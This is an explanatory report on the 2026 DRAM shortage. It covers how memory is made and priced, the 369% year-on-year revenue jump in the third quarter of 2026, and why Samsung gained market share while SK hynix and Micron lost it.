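# The 2026 memory shortage and the nearly fivefold rise in DRAM revenue

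## What DRAM is, who makes it and how it is priced

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the fast working memory of computers, phones and AI servers. On 5 November 2026 the market-research firm Counterpoint Research reported that world DRAM revenue had risen 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that Samsung Electronics of South Korea took 38% of that revenue and that most of the rise came from higher prices.

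### The memory cell

A DRAM chip is a grid of billions of cells, each of which holds one bit, a 0 or a 1. In each cell, a capacitor stores a small charge, and a transistor acts as a switch between the capacitor and the bitline, a wire shared by the cells in a column. Robert Dennard of IBM devised this arrangement in 1967. Every kind of DRAM on the market still uses it, as Woo, Elsasser and colleagues note in *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands* (2026), an engineering tutorial from Samsung and the chip designer Rambus.

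*The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024), a primer from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a freshly written cell holds a charge of only about 40,000 electrons. To read a cell, the chip opens the gate and lets the charge flow onto the bitline. The bitline has roughly five times the cell's capacitance, so its voltage moves by only about a sixth, or 1/(1 + 5), of the initial voltage difference between the two. An amplifier at the end of the bitline detects this small change and drives the line to a full 0 or 1. This also writes the value back into the cell, whose charge was drained by the read.

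Charge also leaks away when nothing reads the cell, which is why the memory is called "dynamic". The memory controller, the circuit that manages traffic between processor and memory, therefore triggers a rewrite of every row many times a second. The usual interval is 32 milliseconds in DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, and 64 milliseconds in the older DDR4, according to *ColumnKeeper* (2026), a study of DRAM errors. When the power goes off, the rewriting stops and the data disappear.

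NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives and in the storage of phones, keeps its contents without power and packs bits more densely than DRAM. It is also far slower to access. Woo and colleagues put access to DRAM at about a tenth of a microsecond and access to a solid-state drive at about a tenth of a millisecond, a thousand times longer. Li, Abdurraman and colleagues point out in *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) that NAND also tolerates only a limited number of writes. A computer therefore keeps its files in NAND and copies into DRAM whatever the processor is working on. DRAM and NAND are sold in separate markets, and the DRAM figures exclude NAND. In October 2026 the price of a benchmark DDR4 chip for PCs rose 5.8% to a record $27.50, while the price of a benchmark NAND chip stayed flat after 21 months of increases.

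### DDR, LPDDR and HBM

The kinds of DRAM differ in the circuits around the cells and in the packaging. DDR ("double data rate") is the ordinary memory in desktop PCs and servers. Manufacturers mount the chips on small plug-in boards called DIMMs, which owners can replace or add to. Servers mostly use a version called the RDIMM, which has an extra chip, called a register, that keeps signals clean when a board carries a lot of memory.

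LPDDR is low-power DRAM. It saves energy by using short wires and special sleep modes, but it has to sit close to the processor, and device makers normally solder it in place. Phones and thin laptops use it to extend battery life. AI servers, which are limited by electricity and heat, have recently begun using it too. Nvidia's Grace processor, which feeds data to the company's AI chips, carries up to 480 gigabytes of it. Another kind, GDDR, is used in graphics cards. All of these count as conventional DRAM.

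High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM designed for fast data transfer. Its makers stack eight, twelve or more DRAM chips, run more than a thousand vertical wires through the stack, and place it beside an AI processor on a shared piece of silicon. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data connections, compared with 1,024 for its predecessor, HBM3E, and 16 for a single LPDDR chip. With more connections, the processor spends less time waiting for the numbers that make up an AI model.

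HBM's speed requires a lot of silicon. Patel and colleagues estimated in *The Memory Wall* that the vertical wires make an HBM chip about twice the size of a standard DDR chip of the same capacity, and stacking also ruins some working chips. In 2024 HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5. All kinds of DRAM share the same cells and most of the same manufacturing steps, so a company can switch production from one to another, but using more silicon for HBM leaves less for laptop memory.

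### Wafers and process nodes

Makers build DRAM on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they then cut into hundreds of chips. A factory's capacity is measured in wafers per month, but its customers pay for bits. The number of bits it can sell is the number of wafers it processes, times the bits that fit on each wafer, times the yield, which is the share of chips that work.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Newer nodes have smaller cells, so they fit more bits on the same wafer. Patel, Wang and Xie, also of SemiAnalysis, estimate in *Memory Mania* (2026) that Samsung's most advanced node, 1c, gives about 70% more bits per wafer than its 1a node, two generations older, if the yields are equal. Yields on a new node are lower at first, and even with a 70% density advantage, the new node produces less than the old one until its yield reaches about 59% of the old one's.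 Factories also lose production while engineers swap equipment. A maker that changes nodes during a shortage may therefore have less to sell for a time before its output rises.

New process nodes used to add much more to supply than they do now. In the industry's fastest decades, the density of DRAM rose about a hundredfold every ten years; over the past decade it has roughly doubled. The capacitors are now about a hundred times as tall as they are wide, and if they shrink further they hold too little charge for the amplifiers to detect reliably. Li and colleagues judge that the cost of DRAM has stagnated for 15 years, and that smaller cells are still feasible but no longer cheaper. More of any increase in supply now has to come from additional wafers, which require new buildings once existing plants are full. Patel and colleagues overstated this in *The Memory Wall* when they wrote that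 only new factories could increase supply, since their firm later reported a 70% gain for the 1c node.

### The makers

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the DRAM market. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had DRAM revenue of $72.8 billion, SK hynix $55.3 billion and Micron $39.8 billion, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm whose figures Evertiq summarises in *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Together the three companies earned about 87% of the world's DRAM revenue. All three make HBM as well as conventional DRAM.

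The Chinese DRAM maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) ranks fourth, with 9% of revenue by Counterpoint's count, according to the Chinese news report *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (凤凰网, 2026).

The Taiwanese firms Nanya, Winbond and PSMC are much smaller. Nanya had revenue of nearly $4.2 billion in the quarter, Winbond about $1.5 billion and PSMC $200 million from its own products. Together, these sales made up about 3% of the market. PSMC also manufactures DRAM for other companies. All three firms use older nodes, and they gain customers for older types of chip as the three leaders convert their production lines to newer types. This helps them in a shortage, and the revenue of all three grew faster during the quarter than that of any of the leaders.

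### Contract prices, spot prices and long agreements

Most DRAM is sold under contract. A large buyer, such as a PC maker or a cloud company, negotiates a price with a supplier for a month or a quarter and takes delivery over that period. The rest is sold on the spot market, where distributors, module makers, brokers and some manufacturers trade chips for immediate delivery. Contracts covered more than 90% of the market in 2019, according to TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019).

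The public learns spot and contract prices mainly from research firms, which use different evidence for each. DRAMeXchange, the division of TrendForce that publishes the best-known series, describes its methods in its *Price Information Center*. It runs its own trading department and updates spot quotes three times a day, mainly from actual transactions. For thinly traded chips, it also considers bids and asking prices. Contract terms are confidential, so it asks PC makers what they paid and memory makers what they charged, then publishes only the high, low and average. Separate surveys cover server modules monthly and phone memory quarterly. A published contract price is therefore an average of private deals, which may differ considerably depending on the customer's size and relationship with the supplier.

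The spot price moves before the contract price and often indicates its direction, but not always. In July 2019 spot prices rose by 24% on average after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea. The contract price of a standard 8-gigabyte DDR4 module fell 10.5% in the same month, from $28.50 to $25.50, because makers held three to five months of unsold stock and few buyers were paying the new spot quotes. TrendForce (2026) reported that in early March 2026 the spot price was again above the contract price, this time during a shortage, and that trading was light because buyers were waiting for the next quarter's contract talks.

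More large buyers are now signing agreements that run for several years, so they rely less on the spot market, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. Many of these agreements cap the price. TrendForce estimates that price caps cover nearly half of the volume customers buy, and gives them as one reason it expects contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise by a comparatively slow 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026. Prices still rose in the third quarter, mainly because North American cloud companies ordered additional RDIMMs after signing their long-term agreements, according to Evertiq. Reported prices may therefore depend mostly on how much buyers need beyond their agreed volumes.

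### From a chip to dollars per gigabit

Shops and computer makers quote memory in gigabytes (GB), while the DRAM industry counts its output in gigabits (Gb). One gigabyte is eight gigabits. A common DRAM chip holds 16 Gb, or 2 GB, so a 16 GB module for a PC needs eight chips.

The contract price of one 16 Gb DDR5 chip went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, in figures that TechRadar cites. Counterpoint's average selling price for the third quarter, which is revenue from all kinds of DRAM divided by the bits shipped, was $1.90 per gigabit. In common units:

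| | DDR5 contract price, October 2025 | DDR5 contract price, September 2026 | Average for all DRAM, third quarter 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gigabit | $0.54 | $3.00 | $1.90 |
| One gigabyte | $4.35 | $24.00 | $15.20 |
| One 16 Gb chip | $8.70 | $48.00 | $30.40 |
| Eight chips, for a 16 GB module | $69.60 | $384.00 | $243.20 |

The September contract price is more than 50% higher than the quarterly average. The contract price covers one product at the end of the quarter, while the average covers everything that makers sold from July to September. Price ceilings in the long-term agreements probably also explain part of the gap.

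Server memory prices can be converted to a price per gigabit in the same way, although the price of a module also covers the board and the register chip. A 64 GB RDIMM holds 512 Gb. It cost $255 in the third quarter of 2025, or 50 cents per gigabit. Counterpoint Research calculated in January 2026 that a price of $1,000 would be $1.95 per gigabit.

### Why the market swings

Shared technical standards make one company's DDR5 chip a close substitute for another's, so makers compete mainly on price, and a small surplus or shortfall moves the price for everyone. In *Memory Mania*, Patel and colleagues write that demand can change within weeks, while factories cost billions of dollars, take years to build and need more time to reach good yields. When demand jumps, buyers bid against one another for a nearly fixed supply, and some order more than they need for fear of getting less, which makes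 the shortage look larger than it is. High profits then lead every maker to expand at about the same time, so the new capacity arrives together, sometimes after demand has cooled. Most of a factory's cost is spent by the time it opens, so its owner is better off running it as long as the price covers materials, power and wages. Moves to newer nodes that began in the good years also keep adding bits during the slump. Prices can therefore fall a long way before output does. More than 20 companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s, and losses have since driven most of them out.

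## What the third-quarter 2026 figures show

DRAM makers took in nearly $200 billion between July and September 2026, 4.69 times as much as in the same months of 2025. The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, while makers shipped only about 4% more bits than in the previous quarter, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026), which reports Counterpoint's findings. Jeongku Choi, an analyst at Counterpoint, described the boom as a supercycle in prices but not yet in volumes.

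Revenue grew at very different rates across the main types of DRAM. Over the year, DDR revenue rose 500%, LPDDR revenue rose nearly 400%, and HBM revenue rose only about 100%. HBM therefore makes up a smaller share of the market than it did in 2025.

Gartner (2026) puts world revenue from all memory, including NAND, at $220 billion for 2025. DRAM alone brought in roughly nine-tenths of that in a single quarter of 2026. Gartner expects memory to account for 54% of all semiconductor revenue in 2026, up from 27% in 2025.

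### A second count of the same market

TrendForce puts DRAM revenue for the quarter at $192.6 billion, Evertiq reports. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) put the total for the third quarter of 2025 at $41.4 billion, so revenue rose 365%, to 4.65 times the year-earlier figure. Applying Counterpoint's 369% increase to the same year-earlier figure gives $194 billion, which also fits the description "nearly $200 billion". The two firms' totals may therefore differ by only about 1%.

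Both firms can draw on the same company accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. DRAM makers publish their revenue every quarter, usually with a rough indication of how much bit shipments and average prices changed. According to TrendForce figures reported by I-Connect007, Samsung's revenue rose 43% in the fourth quarter of 2025, its average selling price rose about 40%, and its bit shipments rose by a low single-digit percentage. These figures are consistent, since 1.43 divided by 1.40 is about 1.02, or 2% more bits. SK hynix's revenue rose 25.2% and its average price rose by a percentage in the mid-20s, so its shipments barely changed. A research firm can combine these quarterly changes to track each maker's volumes and prices over time, but "low single digits" could mean 1% or 3%, and the error builds up over several quarters.

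Companies also close their books on different dates. Micron's latest quarter ran from June to August, according to Counterpoint's parallel count of the NAND market, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026). When prices are rising by about 20% a quarter, sales made one month earlier bring in about 6% less. If a research firm used Micron's own quarter without adjusting for this, it would miss about $2.5 billion, or a little over 1% of the world total. Samsung and SK hynix report in won, so the dollar total also depends on the exchange rate.

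DRAM revenue totals also depend on whose sales they include. PSMC's revenue from its own DRAM rose 74.2% over the quarter, but its revenue with contract manufacturing included rose 47%. Customers resell the chips that PSMC makes for them, so a total that included both PSMC's fee and the customer's sale would count some chips twice. PSMC is too small for this to affect the world figure much.

The breakdown by product is less certain than the total. Counterpoint Research's *Memory DRAM Tracker and Forecast Q3 2025* divides the market by brand, application and type, in both bits and revenue. Those divisions depend on knowing what each maker sold, to whom and at what price, but contract terms are confidential. Revenue figures also don't distinguish chips that went into working servers from chips that buyers stockpiled for fear of running short, because both count as sales.

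### Five quarters of growth

TrendForce's totals show when the increase happened.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change on previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2025 | $41.4 billion | +30.9% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29.4% |
| First quarter 2026 | about $97 billion | about +81% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $154.7 billion | +59.5% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $192.6 billion | +24.5% |

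The figure of $97 billion for the first quarter of 2026 is calculated by dividing $154.7 billion by 1.595. Counterpoint also counted $97 billion for that quarter, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, and Telecom Live's *Global DRAM revenue surges 80% sequentially in 1Q26, nears $100 bn milestone* reports the same 80% jump.

In the third quarter of 2025, DRAM makers were still both selling more bits and charging more for them. By late November their stocks were almost gone, and TrendForce warned that shipments would grow much more slowly. Cloud companies had been ordering HBM3E, LPDDR5X and the largest server modules for AI machines. In the fourth quarter they also began fitting out general-purpose servers, which use RDIMMs of many sizes, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). They were willing to pay more to secure supply, and PC and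 phone makers had to match them or lose their allocation.

The steepest price rise followed in the first quarter of 2026, when contract prices for conventional DRAM went up by 93–98%, according to TrendForce figures cited in Silicon Almanac's *The memory cycle*. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports that prices kept rising in the second quarter, while shipments grew only modestly and makers' stocks stayed at historic lows. Most of the small increase in supply went to servers.

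Growth had already slowed by the autumn, though the 369% figure could give the impression that it was still speeding up. TrendForce's 30.9% growth rate for the third quarter of 2025 implies revenue of about $31.6 billion in the quarter before. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was therefore 389% higher than a year earlier, compared with 365% in the third quarter. The increase over the previous quarter also shrank, from about $58 billion in the second quarter to $38 billion in the third. Because a yearly comparison still includes the surge of early 2026, fourth-quarter revenue would be about 260% higher than a year before even if it did not grow from the third quarter.

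### Shipments rose 4% in a quarter, not in a year

钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* reports that revenue rose 369% from a year earlier and shipments rose about 4% from the previous quarter. Several other reports give the two figures together without saying that they cover different periods. TechRadar, for instance, describes revenue as rising 369% at a time when shipments were "up only about 4%". A reader would naturally take both as changes over a year.

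According to Counterpoint, NAND shipments in the same quarter rose 6% from the previous quarter and 14% from a year earlier, while revenue rose about 23% and about 400% over the same periods. Comparing the quarterly rise in shipments with the annual rise in revenue would therefore understate annual volume growth by more than half.

With the periods matched, the quarter's numbers fit together. Revenue divided by the average price gives the number of bits sold:

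$200 billion ÷ $1.90 per gigabit ≈ 105 billion gigabits

That is about 13 billion gigabytes. With TrendForce's slightly lower revenue, the answer is 101 billion gigabits.

Growth in revenue is growth in bits multiplied by growth in price. TrendForce's revenue rose by a factor of 1.245 over the quarter and Counterpoint's bits by a factor of 1.04, so the average price rose by a factor of

1.245 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.20

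or about 20%, from roughly $1.59 to $1.90 per gigabit. This mixes two firms' data, but their revenue totals are close enough for the result to hold within a few points. It also agrees with figures from the bank Barclays, which TechRadar cites: contract prices rose 24% for DDR4 and 20% for DDR5 over three months.

### Splitting the year's growth between price and volume

The same division gives the price increase over the year, but it requires an estimate of how much shipments grew between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Counterpoint projected that DRAM production would grow 24% in 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soared up to 50% in Q4*. If shipments grew that much, the average price rose by a factor of 4.69 ÷ 1.24, or 3.8. The average a year earlier would then have been $1.90 ÷ 3.8, or about 50 cents per gigabit.

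Revenue rose by about $157 billion, from roughly $43 billion to $200 billion. Selling 24% more bits at the old price would have added only $10 billion. Charging the new price for the old number of bits would have added about $119 billion. The other $28 billion came from the price increase on the additional bits.

The 24% probably overstates how much shipments grew between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. It measures production growth over whole calendar years, so part of it reflects growth before the third quarter of 2025. It also leaves out stocks, which makers were running down in that quarter, allowing them to ship more than they produced. A year later they had little stock left to draw on.

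The quarterly reports suggest a lower figure for shipment growth. Samsung's shipments rose by about 2% in the fourth quarter of 2025, and SK hynix's hardly changed. TrendForce had forecast that the average contract price, including HBM, would rise 80–85% in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue rose about 81% that quarter, so if the forecast was right, shipments hardly grew. They rose "modestly" in the second quarter and by 4% in the third. If shipments rose 2%, 0%, 4% and 4% in the four quarters, they rose about 10% over the year.

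The table shows how much the answer depends on this assumption. Its last column gives price's share of the growth, calculated as the logarithm of the price factor divided by the logarithm of 4.69. This is the usual method for two factors that multiply.

| Growth in bits shipped over the year | Price, third quarter 2026 as a multiple of 2025 | Average price a year earlier, per gigabit | Part of revenue growth due to price |
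| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% (the misreading) | 4.5 | $0.42 | 97% |
| 10% (from quarterly reports) | 4.3 | $0.45 | 94% |
| 24% (Counterpoint's production forecast) | 3.8 | $0.50 | 86% |

The misreading has little effect on the main conclusion, because higher prices account for about nine-tenths of the growth under either of the better assumptions. But it does mislead about supply, because it makes the industry's output seem almost unchanged over a year.

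Server modules cost 50 cents per gigabit in the third quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint data repeated by the minor site AIgazine. That price is consistent with these estimates, but it does not show whether 45 or 50 cents is more accurate, because the price of a module includes the board, and the average for all DRAM includes cheaper and more expensive types.

### Why HBM's share fell

Some accounts of Counterpoint's findings omit the period over which HBM revenue nearly doubled, but the increase must be year on year, like the figures for DDR and LPDDR. HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell, so total DRAM revenue must have grown faster than HBM revenue. The total rose 4.69 times over the year but only by about a quarter over three months, so a near-doubling of HBM revenue within the quarter would have raised HBM's share sharply.

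HBM's new share is then its old share multiplied by 2 and divided by 4.69, or about 43% of what it was. The old share can be estimated from the growth rates of the three types. Call the shares of DDR, LPDDR and HBM in the third quarter of 2025 *d*, *l* and *h*. Ignoring graphics memory and other small categories, they add up to 1, and each one multiplied by its growth must add up to the growth of the whole market:

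6*d* + 5*l* + 2*h* = 4.69

These two equations have three unknowns, so the answer depends on how conventional revenue was divided between DDR and LPDDR.

| DDR's part of conventional DRAM revenue, 2025 | HBM's share, third quarter 2025 | HBM's share, third quarter 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 21% | 9% |
| 50% | 23% | 10% |
| 60% | 25% | 11% |

HBM's share of DRAM revenue probably fell from between a fifth and a quarter to about a tenth. These shares are inferred from rounded growth rates and are not published figures. HBM's earlier share could have been anywhere from 10% to 33% if conventional revenue had been almost all DDR or almost all LPDDR, but neither extreme is plausible because both types have large markets.

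HBM revenue grew from roughly $10 billion to $20 billion, contributing about 6% of the year's total increase in DRAM revenue. Nearly all of the increase came from sales of conventional memory, though HBM also contributed indirectly, because making it leaves less silicon for DDR and LPDDR.

One reason is that HBM's price rose much less than that of conventional DRAM, which has closed most or all of the gap since 2024. MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint, says HBM prices are now starting to catch up with those of other DRAM, according to Le Monde Informatique. Hwang expects HBM4 to reach about $4 per gigabit, compared with about $2 for DRAM in general.

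The other reason Counterpoint gives is AI companies' shift towards agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Agents spend much of their time searching files and running ordinary software. This work falls to general-purpose processors (CPUs), which use conventional DRAM, while the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the AI model use HBM. By Counterpoint's count, AI data centres used to install four GPUs for each CPU, now install two, and may move towards one. Each CPU also comes with more memory. Nvidia's Vera Rubin server racks have 1.5 terabytes of DRAM per CPU socket, nearly three times as much as the previous generation.

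This helps to explain why LPDDR revenue rose almost fivefold even though phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%, according to TechRadar. Higher prices account for most of the increase, but AI servers also took more LPDDR. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* lists LPDDR5X among the products whose shipments to AI servers rose in the second quarter.

### Why quoted prices are higher than the average

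News reports often illustrate the shortage with the price of a single chip or module. Most of these prices are well above $1.90 per gigabit.

| Product | Quoted price | Per gigabit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average for all DRAM, third quarter 2026 | – | $1.90 |
| 16 Gb DDR5 chip, contract, September 2026 | $48 | $3.00 |
| 8 Gb DDR4 chip for PCs, October 2026 | $27.50 | $3.44 |
| 64 GB DDR5 kit in shops, September 2026 | $1,300–1,400 | $2.54–2.73 |
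| Server modules at the 2018 peak | – | about $1.00 |

The DDR5 price is from the end of the quarter, but that timing explains only a small part of the difference. If the chip's price rose by 20% over the three months, in line with the Barclays figure, it averaged about $45 across the quarter, or $2.83 per gigabit. That is still 93 cents above the average for all DRAM.

Long-term agreements probably account for much of the rest, since a benchmark for new contracts does not include what customers with capped prices pay. If, for example, half of all bits sold at $2.83 per gigabit, the other half, sold under price ceilings, would have to average 97 cents for the overall average to be $1.90. Real deals vary far more than this, but the example shows how large the discount under older agreements could be. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* provides some direct evidence of the effect, attributing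 SK hynix's slower price growth at that time to the structure of its long-term contracts.

For the same reason, benchmark prices have risen faster than the average price. The 16 Gb DDR5 chip cost 5.5 times as much in September 2026 as in October 2025, while the average price of DRAM rose about fourfold over the year. Estimating the industry's revenue from the chip's price would give a figure far too high.

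The DDR4 chip costs more per gigabit than the DDR5 chip, even though it is older and slower, because the large makers are converting their production lines to newer types of memory. Owners of existing equipment cannot always switch to DDR5, since machines built for DDR4 do not accept it. They have to compete for a shrinking supply, so the price of DDR4 is a poor guide to the price of memory in new computers.

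Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found that the shop price of 64 GB DDR5 kits had risen from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400 in a year. Per gigabit, the kits still cost less in September than the contract price of a bare DDR5 chip. Shop prices would normally be the highest of all, because they include the costs and margins of module makers and retailers. Retailers may have been selling modules made from chips bought earlier in the year at lower prices. If so, shop prices had further to rise even without another increase in the contract price.

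## Why Samsung leads with 38% and who lost share

Every large DRAM maker had several times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Samsung and the Chinese maker CXMT grew faster than the market, and SK hynix and Micron grew more slowly. The table combines Counterpoint's revenue shares, reported by Le Monde Informatique, with TrendForce's, reported by Evertiq. The last column is the market's growth, 4.69 times, multiplied by the change in each company's share.

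| | Counterpoint, third quarter 2025 | Counterpoint, third quarter 2026 | TrendForce, third quarter 2026 | Revenue as a multiple of a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 37.8% | 5.4 |
| SK hynix | 33% | 29% | 28.7% | 4.1 |
| Micron | 26% | 21% | 20.6% | 3.8 |
| CXMT | 5% | 9% | – | about 8 |

CXMT's multiple is the least certain, because a share rounded to 5% could be anything from 4.5% to 5.5%.

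### How Samsung regained first place

Samsung lost its lead in DRAM to SK hynix in early 2025 because its HBM sold poorly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Reclaims Top Spot in Global DRAM Market*. The quarterly shares below come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), with the November figures added.

| | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
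| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | 33% | 33% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| SK hynix | 39% | 33% | 32% | 29% | 25% | 29% |
| Micron | 22% | 26% | 22% | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT | 4% | 5% | 8% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

In the third quarter of 2025, Samsung and SK hynix were so close that research firms disagreed about which was ahead. LaPedus reported in *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* that Counterpoint at first put SK hynix at 34% and Samsung at 33%. Counterpoint later revised SK hynix down to 33%. TrendForce also had SK hynix slightly ahead, while China Flash Market put Samsung first, by 34.8% to 34.4%.

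TrendForce and China Flash Market nearly agreed on SK hynix's DRAM revenue but differed on Samsung's. The growth rates in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* imply that TrendForce counted about $13.75 billion for SK hynix and about $13.5 billion for Samsung. China Flash Market counted $13.79 billion for SK hynix and $13.94 billion for Samsung. Samsung publishes only its total memory revenue, including NAND, as heise's *Samsung benefits most from the memory crisis* points out, so each firm has to estimate how much of it is DRAM. The 3% difference between their estimates was enough to put Samsung ahead of SK hynix in China Flash Market's count but behind it in TrendForce's.

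In the next quarter, Samsung's lead was too large for such errors to change the ranking. TrendForce estimated Samsung's DRAM revenue at $19.3 billion and SK hynix's at $17.2 billion, and Samsung has stayed in first place since.

TrendForce, which publishes shares to one decimal place, shows Samsung's share falling from 39.4% in the second quarter of 2026 to 37.8% in the third. Samsung's revenue grew 19.4% over the quarter, while the market grew 24.5%. Counterpoint's figure of 38% for the third quarter would make Samsung's share flat, because Counterpoint has lowered its second-quarter figure to 38%. Its August report had put that figure at 39%, Samsung's highest share since 2024.

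### How a company can grow threefold and lose share

A company's share changes by the ratio of its own growth to the market's. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix's DRAM revenue was 214% higher than a year earlier, or 3.14 times as large, according to the text of Counterpoint's August report in ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. The market was 4.85 times as large. SK hynix had started from 39%, so its new share was

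39% × 3.14 ÷ 4.85 ≈ 25%

Much of the difference in growth came from what each company sells. Conventional DRAM prices surged, while the average price of HBM was lower than a year earlier. HBM3E had become cheaper, and HBM4 was late to launch. SK hynix sells more HBM than any other company, so a large part of its revenue came from products whose prices were not rising. Samsung sold the most conventional DRAM and gained the most from the surge in its price.

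We can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that HBM made up 23% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, the middle of the range inferred above. SK hynix had 56% of HBM revenue at the time, Samsung 23% and Micron 21%. On that assumption, HBM accounted for about 39% of SK hynix's DRAM revenue, but only 16% of Samsung's and 19% of Micron's. HBM revenue doubled over the following year, so conventional DRAM revenue must have grown about 5.5-fold for the whole market to grow 4.69-fold. If each company's HBM and conventional revenue had grown at those rates, their shares of the DRAM market would have changed as follows.

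| | Share, third quarter 2025 | Share expected from product mix alone | Actual share, third quarter 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | 33% | 35% | 38% |
| SK hynix | 33% | 29% | 29% |
| Micron | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| CXMT | 5% | 6% | 9% |

Product mix is enough to explain SK hynix's loss of market share over the year, but it explains less than half of Samsung's gain and little of CXMT's. Based on product mix alone, Micron should have gained slightly, but it lost share.

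Several factors likely contributed to Samsung's three-point gain in market share. Its average price rose about 40% in the last quarter of 2025, more than SK hynix's or Micron's. In the second quarter of 2026, its bit shipments grew faster than theirs, which Evertiq attributes to an early start on mass production of HBM4. Samsung's share of HBM revenue also rose, but HBM is now such a small part of the market that this added only about one point to its overall share.

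### SK hynix's fall and recovery

SK hynix's actual share matched its expected share, but it varied a lot during the year. TrendForce put it at 28.8% in the first quarter of 2026, 24.9% in the second and 28.7% in the third. Product mix changes too slowly to explain all of that variation.

This calculation for SK hynix's fall in the second quarter assumes that total HBM revenue was about $15 billion in both the first and second quarters, halfway between the estimates for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. SK hynix had 58% of that revenue in the first quarter. If its HBM revenue had stayed flat and its conventional revenue had grown with the market, its share of DRAM revenue would have slipped to about 27%, but it fell two points further.

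MS Hwang of Counterpoint attributes the rest to SK hynix having signed long-term agreements earlier than its competitors. A price agreed early in a shortage is soon below the market price, even if it can move between a floor and a ceiling. TrendForce gives the same reason.

SK hynix's revenue then recovered, rising 43.4% in the third quarter from $38.6 billion to $55.3 billion. Most of that increase of nearly $17 billion can't have come from HBM, although SK hynix's HBM4 shipments began in earnest that quarter. Worldwide HBM revenue was only about $20 billion in the quarter, and SK hynix's share of it had been 50% in the quarter before. Samsung was also shipping more HBM4, and it grew more slowly than the market.

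The increase must therefore have come mainly from conventional DRAM, and from its price, since the industry's shipments grew only 4%. TrendForce says SK hynix had the strongest price growth of the three leading makers because it sharply raised prices for cloud customers. Across the market, contract prices for conventional DRAM rose just 13–18%, according to TrendForce figures in the Korean news report *삼성전자, 영업익 100조 '新기록'…글로벌 테크기업 새 역사 썼다* (권, 2026). SK hynix was probably catching up after a quarter in which its contracts held prices down. Its long-term agreements allow for this, since the company says they reflect market conditions within an agreed price range (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*). It may also have sold cloud companies extra modules outside those agreements, but the published figures don't separate the two.

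### Did Micron fix its prices too early?

Micron's share fell from 26% to 22% in the last quarter of 2025 and was 21% three quarters later. heise mentions a report, without naming its source, that Micron signed supply contracts earlier than its competitors and so benefited from the price increases later than they did.

TrendForce's figures for that quarter support the report. Micron's revenue rose about 12% although it shipped 4% less memory, so its average price rose about 17% (1.12 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.17). Samsung's average price rose about 40%, and SK hynix's rose by a percentage in the mid-20s. With steady shipments, Micron's revenue would have grown about 17%, still well below the market's 29.4%. Most of the share Micron lost that quarter was therefore due to its prices rising less than its rivals' did.

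The report about Micron is compatible with Hwang's statement that SK hynix signed early. The report concerns supply contracts that affected prices in late 2025, while Hwang was explaining why multi-year agreements held back SK hynix's prices in spring 2026. Neither account has Samsung signing first, and Samsung gained the most share of the three.

If early contracts only delayed Micron's price increases, it should have caught up when they expired, and it partly did. Its revenue grew in line with the market in the first quarter of 2026 and faster in the second, by 65.5% against 59.5%. *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026) reports that in the company's own accounts for March to May, its average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the low 60s. In August Neil Shah, Counterpoint's vice president of research, thought Micron was likely to pass SK hynix soon.

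Micron's revenue rose only 10.4% in the third quarter, and SK hynix finished the quarter with 39% more DRAM revenue than Micron. Contracts from 2025 probably don't explain a slowdown this late. Newer ones may explain it better. In June, Micron disclosed long-term agreements worth at least $100 billion in enforceable revenue, but it is unknown whether their terms held back its prices in the summer.

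TrendForce appears to adjust for Micron's accounting quarters, which end a month before those of Samsung and SK hynix. It credited Micron with $36.0 billion of DRAM revenue for the second quarter of 2026, while Micron itself reported $31.3 billion for March to May. With prices rising by more than half in a quarter, moving the period one month later could easily account for the 15% difference.

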